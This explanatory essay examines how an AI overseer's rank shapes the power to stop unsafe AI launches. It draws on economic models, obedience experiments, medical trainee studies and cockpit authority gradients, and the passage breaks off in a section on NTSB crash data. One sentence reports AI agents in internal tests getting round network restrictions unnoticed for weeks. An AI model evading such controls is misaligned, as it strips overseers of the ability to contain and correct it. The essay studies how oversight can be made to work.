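# Rank and the veto: how an AI overseer's place in the hierarchy affects the power to say stop

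## What is an AI overseer's veto, and where can it fail?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and step in when something looks unsafe. An *AI overseer* is a person or committee whose job includes objecting to an unsafe AI output, release or operation. Some overseers can only object, but others hold a *veto*, the power to stop an action even if the people who want to take it disagree. Many overseers are junior to the people they would have to stop. This difference in organisational level, the *rank gap*, may affect whether an overseer speaks, whether anyone listens, and what happens to the overseer afterwards.

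Overseers hold very different positions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who reads a head scan, decides that an AI tool has analysed it wrongly and rejects the tool's output, a decision that concerns one output and one patient. In a military headquarters that uses AI to suggest targets, a lawyer advises the commander on whether a strike would be lawful. This lawyer is an *embedded overseer*, someone who works inside the unit they oversee. An AI company may ask a safety lead or a committee to review a whole model before anyone uses it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the models they run internally, proposes an overseeing board whose approval staff would need before using a new system. Higher still, a company's board of directors can form a committee of its own members, as OpenAI's board did in 2024 with its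 Safety and Security Committee.

The lawyer, the safety lead and the board committee have to stop people, whereas the radiologist rejects a machine's output. A machine has no rank, so rejecting its output opposes nobody, at least until a manager wants staff to accept outputs quickly. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

### Advice, sign-off, holds and overrides

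An overseer in an *advisory role* may object, but someone else decides. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that such evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Its definition of control excludes recommending a stop, requesting a delay and publishing concerns.

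*Required sign-off* is stronger because the action cannot go ahead until the overseer approves it. In practice this can amount to a veto, except when the overseer says nothing. If a nervous junior has only a veto and stays silent, the launch proceeds, whereas it would wait if the junior's sign-off were required.

A *hold* stops the action for a limited time, or until someone meets a stated condition. Before a rocket launch, for example, the launch team polls every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket without the objector having to persuade the others. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies a graded version to a proposed national project to build artificial general intelligence. Any staff member, however junior, who worried about imminent and extreme risk could trigger an initial halt, but longer pauses would need increasingly senior sign-off.

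An *override* is a decision by someone with more authority to go ahead despite the overseer's objection. Many papers on AI tools also use the word for a person discarding a machine's recommendation, but *reject* is clearer for that. A veto binds only people who cannot override it. A safety lead may be able to stop a product manager but not the chief executive, for whom the safety lead's objection is only advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish a map of who holds each power, who can override it, and which body must be told about the override.

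*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper on military uses of AI research, defines an institutional veto as formal authority to halt the later use or distribution of research once a credible risk of weaponisation appears. It pairs the veto with protection against retaliation, and offers a toy model of why ethics review fails without a veto. If $n$ people share responsibility for a decision, and $\alpha$ is the probability that each of them coordinates with the rest, the enforceable fraction of responsibility is $\alpha^{n-1}/n$. With the default values of six people and $\alpha = 0.95$, that is about 13 per cent. The model simply assumes that a binding veto raises it to 100 per cent.

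Real vetoes do not come with that guarantee. *Formal authority* is the right, on paper, to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over what happens. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad formal powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023. They call the authority to stop something "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

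### What "rank" runs together

*Rank* can mean *organisational level*, where a post sits on the chart. People also use it for the *reporting line*, the chain of people who direct, appraise and promote someone, or for *control over the overseer's career*, meaning who actually decides pay, promotion and the next posting. The boss usually has that control, but a promotion board or the funder of a fixed-term contract can hold it from outside the chain. *Removal protection* is separate from all three, a rule that makes it hard to dismiss, demote or reassign an overseer for objecting.

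Rank and the freedom to object often don't go together. On a Toyota assembly line, even workers of very low rank can pull the "andon cord" and stop the whole factory, and nobody may punish them for doing so. The chief AI officers of US federal agencies have high rank but conflicting duties. A government text hosted by the ACLU (2025) puts the chief AI officer of a large agency in the Senior Executive Service or an equivalent grade, near the top of the career civil service. Yet the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on federal AI policy redefines these officials as "change agents and AI advocates", while still expecting them to mitigate the risks of higher-impact systems. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* likewise describes a post that combines ensuring compliance with championing the agency's AI strategy. Someone in that post is senior enough to object to the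 agency's use of AI, but also has a duty to promote it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues mostly treat an overseer's protections separately. They want the person who challenges a decision to have pay and promotion that do not depend on the decision going through, and they want a pooled fund, not the individual company, to pay outside evaluators. But they also write that the person who can stop a decision should not report to the chief executive, so that the company cannot dismiss that person. This inference seems too quick, because a separate reporting line does not by itself prevent dismissal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* makes a similar point about boards: what an external board can achieve depends on who can disband or overrule it. Its example is OpenAI's previous board, which ranked at least as high as any overseer in the company could. That board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and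 lost most of its own members within days, when he returned.

### Five steps, and a rank gap at each

For a veto to protect anyone, and to go on doing so, five things have to go right:

1. The overseer notices the problem.
2. The overseer voices an objection.
3. The objection reaches the person who decides.
4. The stop holds.
5. The overseer keeps the post.

In an invented case, a hospital group has an AI tool that sorts head scans by urgency, and it plans to extend the tool to a second hospital on Monday. Dana, a clinical safety officer two levels below the director of operations, has written authority to hold the launch. The tool misses more bleeds on the second hospital's older scanners. The trial results went to a directors' meeting that Dana does not attend, so she finds out only on Thursday, from a technician. She knows that the director appraises her manager, and her email on Friday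 mentions "some concerns about scanner compatibility" but avoids the word *hold*. Her manager, who does not want to give the director bad news, lists the email in a weekly summary as an item under review. On Sunday Dana rings the director herself and invokes the hold. He asks the chief executive, who has known him for years and has never met Dana, for permission to go ahead, and gets it within the hour. The following spring a reorganisation moves Dana to a records project. Nobody mentions the scanners, but her successor concludes that invoking a hold can damage a career.

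A rank gap may not always hurt. Dana learned about the scanners because she works near technicians, and a more senior officer might have sat through the directors' meeting without hearing how badly the tool had done. Other failures may have little to do with rank. During 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got round network restrictions. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. Overseers can also have too little time, which a higher rank would not necessarily fix. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

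The risks of failure at each step also compound. If noticing, voicing, reaching the decision maker and holding each go right nine times in ten, independently of one another, the veto works about two times in three, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. In practice the steps are not independent. An overseer that expects to be overridden has less reason to speak up, and one that has seen a predecessor lose the job for it has even less. Whether an overseer keeps its post after a veto may therefore make no difference to the current case, but it matters a good deal for the next one.

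### What the oversight literature means by authority

Researchers have written lists of what an overseer needs, and authority appears on them, though not quite in the sense of rank. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions:

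- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Someone severely short of sleep may not be able to.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to do the job properly, which here means wanting to reduce risk while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

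All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. An overseer with no power to change the outcome is therefore not responsible for it, whatever its job title.

Authority belongs mainly under causal power. The European Union's AI Act obliges organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers authority, and Sterz and colleagues read that duty as partly a demand for causal power. They rule out "pseudo-options", actions that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or acting in a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. Dana's hold comes close to that. But they also note that an unattractive option can still be a real one. If so, a stop that would work but end the overseer's career counts as causal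 power, and the fear of using it belongs elsewhere in the theory, probably as a conflict with fitting intentions. Their example of such a conflict is a hiring manager who must recruit only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the AI system that scores them. They also list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, from domain expertise to exhaustion and time pressure. Seniority is not on the list, though they do not present it as complete.

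Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions. They separate the task that an AI system performs or assists from an oversight layer around it, and divide oversight into three kinds: real-time (single outputs), systemic (patterns across many cases) and compliance (law and contracts). In each, people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. To intervene successfully, they need a feasible action and *oversight capability*, which covers authority, skills, willingness to act, awareness of the situation and coordination with others who share the work. Authority here means that someone has granted the overseer access or permissions, but in their template for documenting real systems it means decision-making power, such as the ability to halt the system. An overseer can have the first without the second, as when an IT department gives a junior analyst the permissions to switch a model off but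 no right to decide whether to do so.

In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, the reporting radiologist can reject individual outputs, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead can suspend its use for the affected conditions. More senior roles have broader powers to stop the tool, but Gaube and colleagues don't say how senior an overseer should be relative to the people who want to carry on. Their template includes reporting lines in the description of the people doing the task, but not in that of the people overseeing them.

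Two other works come closer to Dana's problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists a practical ability to refuse among a reviewer's needs, because routine approval protects little. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that only appear to provide control "fictional human oversight", and recommends checking whether reviewers have organisational protection as well as expertise, time, evidence and authority. Organisational protection is the only item on any of these lists that bears directly on whether the overseer keeps the post.

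### Why the evidence has to come from elsewhere

None of this work measures what happens when an AI overseer objects to a superior. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, find that research on AI oversight is largely either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. To study real practice, they interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise coding agents, AI programs that write and change software with some independence. Twelve worked at one large technology company. The interviews show how people supervise their own tools and what they find difficult, but the research questions did not cover stopping a boss. Sahoo and colleagues, who favour vetoes, say that researchers still need to document and analyse real veto decisions.

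Evidence about rank therefore has to come from professions with longer records, though none matches AI oversight exactly. A military lawyer advises and the commander decides, so that record is about influence more than vetoes. A first officer, the second pilot of an airliner, shares the controls with the captain and can act on the aircraft directly. The first officer would also be in any crash, whereas few AI overseers are exposed in this way to failures of the systems they watch. A compliance officer in a bank checks that colleagues follow the law, and can cost the host unit money by blocking a deal. A safety lead who holds up a model release is in much the same position. The radiologist who rejects an output on the spot is more like the first officer, and the evaluator who works on site but has no power to stop anything is closest to the lawyer.

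## Why would a lower-ranking overseer stay silent or be overruled?

Dana avoided the word *hold* in her email on Friday. Perhaps the director's seniority made her doubt her reading of the scanner results. Or perhaps she was sure of the results but expected to lose the argument and suffer for it later. These explanations call for different remedies, because stronger evidence may embolden an overseer who doubts her judgement but does much less for one who fears her boss. Sociologists have a theory of this self-doubt, and economists have several models of the fear.

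### Rank as a guess about competence

Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch proposed *status characteristics theory* in 1966. It applies to people who share a task and want to get it right. They notice one another's attributes, such as rank, age or education, and form expectations about who will do the task well. *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees* (Thye and Kalkhoff, 2009) describes these expectations as non-conscious and taken for granted. People then defer to whoever they expect to do better, even if the attribute is irrelevant to the task. A director of operations may know nothing about scanners, but the theory predicts that colleagues will treat the director as more likely to be right unless something shows that the title is irrelevant.

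In the standard experiment, two people make a series of difficult judgements, for instance which of two patterns contains more white. Each makes a first choice, learns what the partner chose, and then makes a final choice. The experimenters control what each person learns about the partner's choices, so they can produce a disagreement whenever they like. They then count how often people stay with their first answer, and fit the results to an equation:

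$P(S) = m + q(e_{self} - e_{other})$

- $P(S)$ is the probability that a person stays with their own answer after a disagreement.
- $m$ is the baseline tendency to reject influence, whoever the partner is.
- $q$ is the strength of the effect that expectations have on influence.
- $e_{self}$ and $e_{other}$ are how well the person expects to perform and how well they expect the partner to perform. The difference between them, the *expectation advantage*, is negative for someone who thinks the partner is better.

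Thye and Kalkhoff collected estimates of $m$ and $q$ from 28 experiments. An experiment that Berger and Thomas Conner ran in 1969 with 120 participants is near the middle of the list for both, with $m = 0.6385$ and $q = 0.0953$. The expectation advantages used here, −0.8 for a junior partner and +0.8 for a senior one, are assumed because expectations depend on the situation. The junior then keeps their own answer with probability $0.6385 - 0.0953 \times 0.8 \approx 0.56$, and the senior with probability of about 0.71. If they decide independently, only the junior switches in about 31 per cent of disagreements, and only the senior switches in about 16 per cent. In the rest, both keep their answers or both switch.

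The effect is moderate, but its size is uncertain. With the same assumed expectations, the lowest published estimate of $q$ (0.0052) gives a gap of less than one percentage point between the two partners, and the highest (0.2201) gives a gap of 35 points. Some of the variation comes from the setting. Thye and Kalkhoff found that $q$ was higher when participants introduced themselves over a video link, and lower when a computer ran the session. In the computer version, $m$ was also lower, so people gave way more readily to anyone. Large differences between studies remained after the analysis allowed for setting, number of trials, sample size and how many participants the researchers had excluded, so these results don't establish that rank matters less to an overseer who objects through a ticketing system than to one who objects in a meeting.

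Fear plays almost no part in these experiments, since the partners are strangers and neither will ever evaluate the other. The results suggest that juniors would defer somewhat more often even if objecting carried no risk, much as a junior pilot might trust a captain's reading of an instrument over their own.

### Formal authority and the boss who can take it back

An overseer who trusts her own judgement can still be overruled by a boss who has the last word. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who must choose among several projects without knowing, at first, what any of them would yield. Each can put effort into finding out. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate finds out, the boss approves the subordinate's proposal, because choosing for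 herself could turn out worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

Let $x$ be the probability that the boss learns the facts and $y$ the probability that the subordinate does. The subordinate's proposal decides the outcome when only the subordinate learns them, which happens with probability $(1 - x)y$. A subordinate who learns the facts 80 per cent of the time decides 56 per cent of cases under a boss who learns them 30 per cent of the time, but only 24 per cent under a boss who learns them 70 per cent of the time. The subordinate also has less reason to investigate as $x$ rises, because the boss is more likely to overrule the resulting proposal. If overseers respond in the same way, safety staff whose director keeps overruling them will investigate less and become less likely to notice problems, which is the first of the five steps.

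The model also predicts when a subordinate will withhold information from the boss. Let $\beta$ be the average benefit the subordinate gets from the boss's favourite project, as a fraction of the benefit from their own favourite. On the same scale, the subordinate's expected benefit is $x\beta + (1 - x)y$. Passing on information makes the boss better informed and so raises $x$, which helps the subordinate only if $\beta > y$. An overseer who usually knows the facts ($y = 0.8$) but expects only half the benefit from the boss's choice ($\beta = 0.5$) does better by saying less.

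If the subordinate holds the formal authority instead, this motive for silence disappears, because a well-informed boss can help but not overrule. So a veto may do some good even when nobody uses it, since an overseer who holds one can be frank without the risk of being overruled. Aghion and Tirole allow for an exception. When boss and subordinate want much the same thing and explaining the facts takes effort, a subordinate may explain more than an independent decision maker would.

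The model fits an AI launch awkwardly, though, because the subordinate who gains real authority from an ignorant boss is the one making the proposal, which in a launch is usually the product team. A director with too many projects to follow would approve the launch without looking closely, and would then see an overseer's hold as an interruption. Overload and urgency, which Aghion and Tirole list among the things that strengthen subordinates, would therefore strengthen the product team rather than the overseer. Another item on their list looks more useful, which is that a boss interferes less if several superiors have to agree first. A company could require the same agreement before anyone overrides a hold.

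Aghion and Tirole assume that a contract can give a subordinate an irrevocable right to decide. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy assume instead that a boss inside a firm can always reverse a subordinate's decision. They argue that a subordinate therefore has authority only while the boss gains more from keeping a promise not to interfere than from breaking it.

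Suppose a director gains 10 a year from overseers believing her promise to respect their stops, and she discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. Keeping the promise is then worth 100 to her, so she will respect a stop if overruling it would gain her 60, but not if it would gain her 150. A veto that rests only on the boss's goodwill holds only when she has less to gain from overruling it than from keeping her promise. Dana's hold was in writing, but the chief executive could still overrule it within an hour.

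### Appraisal, bonuses and the safe answer

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, also showed that employees have a reason to conform whenever their pay depends on a boss's subjective judgement of their work. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism. A boss wants an employee to work hard at estimating some quantity, and has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, she can judge the employee's work only by how close it comes to her own estimate. The employee knows this, and shifts the answer towards what the boss seems to believe.

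Suppose Dana's tests suggest the tool misses 8 per cent of bleeds, and she thinks the director expects 2 per cent. Reporting 5 per cent will make her look more competent to him than reporting 8, even though he is only trying to reward careful work and isn't bullying anyone. Prendergast found that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay altogether to keep its employees honest. The case for this seems strongest where the truth rarely comes out, as when an overseer warns of an unlikely disaster.

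Not every model predicts that employees will just agree with their boss. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, point out that when only the employee knows how good their information is, disobeying can make them look competent. Some objections would then be partly for show, and a boss who suspects this has a reason to discount all of them, including the sound ones.

An obvious remedy is to take the overseer out of the boss's reporting line. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, asked when that fails. In their model, a trader proposes one of two assets, and an independent risk manager must sign off on the purchase. Neither outranks the other. The trader's rewards favour the riskier asset. A public signal indicates which asset is more likely to pay off, and it is right with probability $s > 1/2$. Oversight works if the trader proposes the safer asset when the signal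 points to it, because she expects the risk manager to refuse the riskier one.

In a simple version, the risk manager earns the same whichever asset succeeds, and approves an asset with a probability proportional to its chance of paying off. When the signal favours the safer asset, that asset pays off with probability $s$ and the riskier one with probability $1 - s$. Since approval depends on the same probabilities, each of them counts twice, and the trader follows the signal only if

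$\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^2 > \frac{g_{risky}}{g_{safe}}$

where $g_{risky}$ and $g_{safe}$ are what the trader earns if each asset succeeds. With a signal that is right 60 per cent of the time, the left side is 2.25, and with one that is right 70 per cent of the time it is about 5.4. A trader who would earn three times as much from the riskier asset ignores the risk manager in the first case and respects the likely refusal in the second. The overseer has the same independence in both. What differs is the quality of the evidence relative to the size of the bonus.

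Landier and colleagues show that oversight also weakens if the risk manager's own pay rises with the gains on risky assets, or if the assets themselves become riskier. A bank can restore discipline by making it costlier to approve an asset that goes against the signal, but only if the signal carries enough information. They also consider what happens when the trader can reward the risk manager for leniency, for instance with the prospect of a lucrative job on the trading side. The more the trader stands to gain from the riskier asset, the more she can offer. They mention Société Générale, the French bank where Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorised bets lost about €5 billion. Its internal inquiry referred to collusion by a member of the support staff who handled his trades. A safety reviewer who hopes to move to the product team may face the same temptation, even if nobody makes an explicit offer.

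### A threshold for objecting

A simple rule brings most of these pressures together. An overseer objects when

$p \times u \times B > c$

where $p$ is the chance that the concern is right, $u$ the chance that the organisation upholds the objection, $B$ the value the overseer places on avoiding the harm, and $c$ the personal cost of objecting. Dividing by $uB$ shows how sure the overseer has to be before speaking: $p$ must exceed $c/(uB)$. In this invented example, $B$ is 200 for everyone.

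| Overseer | $u$ | $c$ | Objects once $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 0.8 | 10 | about 6% |
| Junior | 0.2 | 30 | 75% |
| Junior whose objections usually succeed | 0.8 | 30 | about 19% |
| Junior with protection from reprisals | 0.2 | 10 | 25% |

The senior and the junior care equally about the harm and may have the same evidence, but the junior needs to be twelve times as sure before speaking up. A junior who thinks a concern is 60 per cent likely to be right will still keep quiet. Protection from reprisals and a better chance of success each lower the junior's threshold considerably, but neither alone lowers it to the senior's. If the junior's chance of success falls below 15 per cent, the threshold rises above 100 per cent, and the junior will keep quiet even when certain.

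Staff in real organisations do seem to weigh these factors. *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, a survey of rehabilitation staff, found that the most commonly named barrier was that speaking up would be ineffective (38 per cent), which corresponds to a low $u$. A quarter named the unpredictable reaction of the person causing the concern, which is closer to $c$. Nurses and therapists reported both barriers more often than physicians did. In one of two written scenarios, respondents with higher status, and those who saw more potential for harm, rated themselves more likely to speak up. These are all self-reports, which may not match what people do.

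The rule leaves out any penalty for silence. Suppose that an overseer who says nothing is blamed if the harm occurs, a personal loss of 40, and that objecting removes the blame even when the objection fails. The junior's threshold then falls from 75 per cent to $30/(40 + 40)$, or 37.5 per cent. Holding overseers responsible for harms they foresaw could therefore prompt more objections, though it could also lead people to write many objections only to protect themselves.

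It also treats objecting as all or nothing, but a nervous person can hint instead. Suppose a hint carries a penalty of 3 for the junior and succeeds one time in twenty. Hinting is then better than silence once $p$ passes 30 per cent, and the option to hint raises the threshold for a formal objection from 75 to 90 per cent. Dana's "some concerns about scanner compatibility" is the kind of hint a person might write when $p$ is between 30 and 90 per cent.

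Status may also lower $p$ itself, if a junior revises their estimate on learning that the director disagrees. Some people object whatever their chances of success, because they think it is their duty. A low threshold is not always good, because an overseer who objects to everything above 6 per cent may stop many harmless launches. After enough false alarms, colleagues will start to ignore their objections, which lowers $u$.

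### What people do under orders

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s are the best-known test of whether people resist an authority. An experimenter told each participant to give another person, the "learner", stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the learner was acting. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants (65 per cent) went all the way to 450 volts. Milgram then varied the situation, and his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) reports three variations that bear directly on rank:

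- *An ordinary man gives the orders.* The experimenter left the room, and a man who seemed to be another participant suggested raising the voltage after each mistake. Four of 20 participants (20 per cent) went to the end.
- *Two authorities disagree.* At 150 volts, one experimenter told the participant to stop and another told him to go on. None of the 20 participants reached the end, and 18 stopped at exactly that point.
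- *Peers rebel.* Two apparent fellow participants refused to continue, one after the other. Only 4 of 40 participants (10 per cent) went to the end.

The same instruction had far less effect when the person giving it lacked the experimenter's position, as a theory of rank should predict. The other two results suggest that the rank gap matters less once someone else supports the objector. A participant who heard one experimenter say "stop" could stop and still be obeying an authority.

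But Milgram's participants only had to refuse to do something themselves, while an overseer usually has to stop somebody else. In a further variation closer to that situation, 16 participants refused to follow the ordinary man, and he took over the shock machine himself while they watched. Most protested, and five physically intervened, but the other 11 let him continue to the maximum shock. He had no rank over them, so stopping another person is evidently hard for reasons besides hierarchy. A safety lead with the same grade as the product manager would face some of that difficulty too.

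Research in Milgram's archive has made his numbers harder to trust. In *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), Gina Perry used the recordings to show that the experimenter sometimes pressed participants well beyond his four scripted prompts. Perry and three colleagues later reanalysed an unpublished test by Milgram's assistant, and reported in 2020 that participants who doubted the shocks were real were more likely to obey. That weakens the 65 per cent figure as a measure of willingness to harm someone. The comparison between variations is less affected if doubters were about equally common in each, but nobody can be sure they were, and some of the groups had only 20 people.

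In a 1966 study by Charles Hofling and his colleagues, an unknown "doctor" telephoned nurses on real hospital wards and asked them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 prepared to do so before an observer stopped them. JoVE, which publishes teaching material on classic experiments, notes that the study compared real reactions with written ones. Nearly all the nurses and students who only read about the situation said they would refuse, which is a reason to be careful with surveys about speaking up.

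Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose. They assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, which is the kind of judgement about competence that status characteristics theory describes. The others never noticed the overdose. A plausible caller and a routine task may be enough to stop people checking.

When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the study in 1977, only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. This time the nurses knew the drug, recognised the name of the doctor who was supposedly calling, and could talk to colleagues. Simply Psychology attributes the different result to the nurses' knowledge of what an overdose would do, which gave them a reason they could state to the doctor. In terms of the threshold, such knowledge raises both $p$ and $u$. But the two studies differed in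 several ways and took place 11 years apart, so they can't show how much each difference mattered.

### Trainees who challenge a senior

Medical simulations come closer to an overseer's position, because a trainee watches a senior colleague make a mistake and has to decide how to respond. The trainees in these studies weren't reviewing an AI system, however, and because they were still learning, they had better reason than a qualified overseer to think the senior person knew best.

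The clearest experiment held rank constant and varied the senior's behaviour. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students helped a surgeon with a simulated operation after learning to burn tissue before cutting it. The surgeon encouraged some students, chosen at random, with remarks like "Your opinion is important", and discouraged the others with remarks like "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later the surgeon told every student to cut without burning. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82 per cent) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30 per cent) in the discouraged group.

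Encouragement does not always have that effect. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor ordered trainee anaesthetists to give blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who was in danger and had refused transfusions. Most complied, and most did not question the order even when the team was deliberately non-hierarchical. A letter to the same journal, *Potential confounder in the ethical dilemma of challenging authority* (2013), questioned the choice of dilemma, because a trainee might go along with the transfusion to save the patient's life, acting on a moral view rather than out of deference. But in the surgical experiment, the order was simply a mistake.

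A lower-ranking person may notice a danger and still not object. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) tested 59 Canadian students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine. Each student assisted an actor playing a senior doctor, who kept trying to put a breathing tube into a mannequin while its simulated oxygen level fell. The doctor brushed off questions and suggestions, and told most of the students that he was responsible for whatever happened. All the students realised that the patient was in danger. Thirty-eight (64 per cent) challenged him directly, for example by telling him to stop, and 21 never did.

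The 21 did speak up. They each made about four suggestions or asked about four questions, compared with three for those who went on to challenge him, and they read the oxygen level aloud more often. Some did almost nothing else as it fell. They were hinting, and the doctor found hints easy to ignore. All 21 had heard him accept responsibility, but so had 28 of those who challenged him, a few of whom answered that they were responsible for the patient too.

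Violato and colleagues gave half the students a distraught relative to deal with, expecting the distraction to make those students more obedient. Instead, among the respiratory therapy students, 17 of 20 challenged the doctor with the relative in the room and only 6 of 20 without her. Perhaps her distress made the danger harder to play down, which would raise $B$. Every student faced a doctor of the same apparent rank, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have challenged an equal.

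Other trainees soften their objections similarly. The eight obstetrics residents in *Facing hierarchy* faced a supervisor whose decision endangered a mother and her baby. One of their strategies was just to report clinical information. Another was to try to sway the supervisor, without contradicting them, by selecting and arranging the facts.

This habit makes it risky to measure overseers' courage by counting how often they speak up. Burtscher (2020) examined 39 simulated emergency teams and found that hierarchy had no significant effect on how often nurses spoke up. Rank might matter less than people think, or nurses under a senior doctor might speak up just as often but more gently. Counting remarks can't show which explanation is right. An AI company that counts the concerns its reviewers log could likewise miss that reviewers are softening them.

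Training people to speak up has had mixed results. In *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017), anaesthesia residents who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than residents with general teamwork training. But *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) found no such improvement after a workshop on speaking up. Violato and colleagues had half of their students write beforehand about the harm that obedience can do and how they would prevent it, and this made no difference either. By comparison, the surgeon who told students that their opinion mattered got most of them to object without teaching them how.

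## Do junior pilots challenge captains, and what made them more likely to?

Since the 1970s, airlines have worked on getting junior pilots to speak up when captains make mistakes. An airliner's captain has the final say, but the first officer's duties include challenging the captain's errors. Older airliners also had a flight engineer, who ranked below both. Captains and first officers usually take turns at the controls. The *flying pilot* handles the aircraft, while the *monitoring pilot* watches the instruments, reads the checklists and calls out errors. A first officer who monitors a captain is therefore overseeing a superior. If there is an accident, the cockpit voice recorder usually preserves their conversation.

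### Steep, flat and inverted gradients

Elwyn Edwards, a British ergonomist, introduced the term *authority gradient* in the 1970s for the difference in perceived authority between two crew members. The difference is one of perception, so two crews with the same ranks can have quite different gradients. The gradient is steep when the captain is domineering and the first officer is timid. Fabre (2018), in *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?*, gives the example of Korean Air cargo flight 8509, whose captain made a disastrous error just after take-off. She writes that the first officer noticed the error and did nothing for fear of reprisal. His motive is an inference, because he died in the crash.

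A gradient can also be too flat, so that nobody takes charge. Fabre's example is the Air France flight from Rio to Paris that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with two first officers at the controls. She credits a clear hierarchy for the safe landing of a US Airways jet on the Hudson River in the same year. She opposes abolishing rank in the cockpit.

In an inverted gradient, the junior person leads. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, describes one case in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). In poor visibility at Detroit in 1990, a DC-9 taxied onto a runway in use, and a Boeing 727 hit it while taking off. The investigators blamed, among other things, "a virtual reversal of roles" between the DC-9's pilots. The captain had recently returned from a long medical leave and relied on a first officer who seemed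 to know the airport. The captain still had the formal authority to stop the aircraft, but the first officer had much of the real authority, and neither stopped it in time. An article in The Conversation also attributes a dangerous landing by Southwest Airlines flight 1248 in Chicago to a captain who gave in to indirect pressure from his first officer.

### Tenerife, 1977

In the deadliest accident in aviation history, a challenge to the captain succeeded once and then failed within a minute. On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 stood ready for take-off at one end of a runway at Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 taxied towards it on the same runway. In the fog, the crews could not see each other and the controllers could not see either aircraft. The KLM captain was the airline's chief instructor on the 747, and about two months earlier he had examined his own first officer for his 747 qualification.

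1. The captain began to push the throttles forward. The first officer told him that they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain stopped, said that he knew, and told him to ask for it.
2. The controller gave them a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. While the first officer was still reading the route back, the captain said "We're going" and started the take-off.
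3. The first officer did not object again. He finished his message with an ambiguous phrase, and the controller thought that the aircraft was waiting in position.
4. The controller told KLM to stand by. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered with each other, and the KLM crew heard mostly a squeal.
5. The KLM crew could hear the next exchange, in which Pan Am promised to report when it was clear of the runway. The KLM flight engineer asked whether Pan Am was not clear yet. The captain answered with an emphatic yes, and nobody asked again.

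About fifteen seconds later the aircraft collided, killing 583 people. The Spanish investigators suggested that the captain's prestige may have made it hard for his crew to imagine him making such a mistake. If so, the crew were held back less by fear than by the self-doubt that status characteristics theory predicts. Dutch investigators put more weight on the ambiguous radio messages. Rank may also have made it harder for the first officer to correct his former examiner a second time so soon after the first.

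### How often was the captain flying?

One crash cannot show how common such silences are. For its 1994 study, the NTSB started with 293 accidents at US airlines between 1978 and 1990. It had investigated 75 of them in depth, and it studied the 37 of those in which it had found that the crew's actions caused or contributed to the accident.

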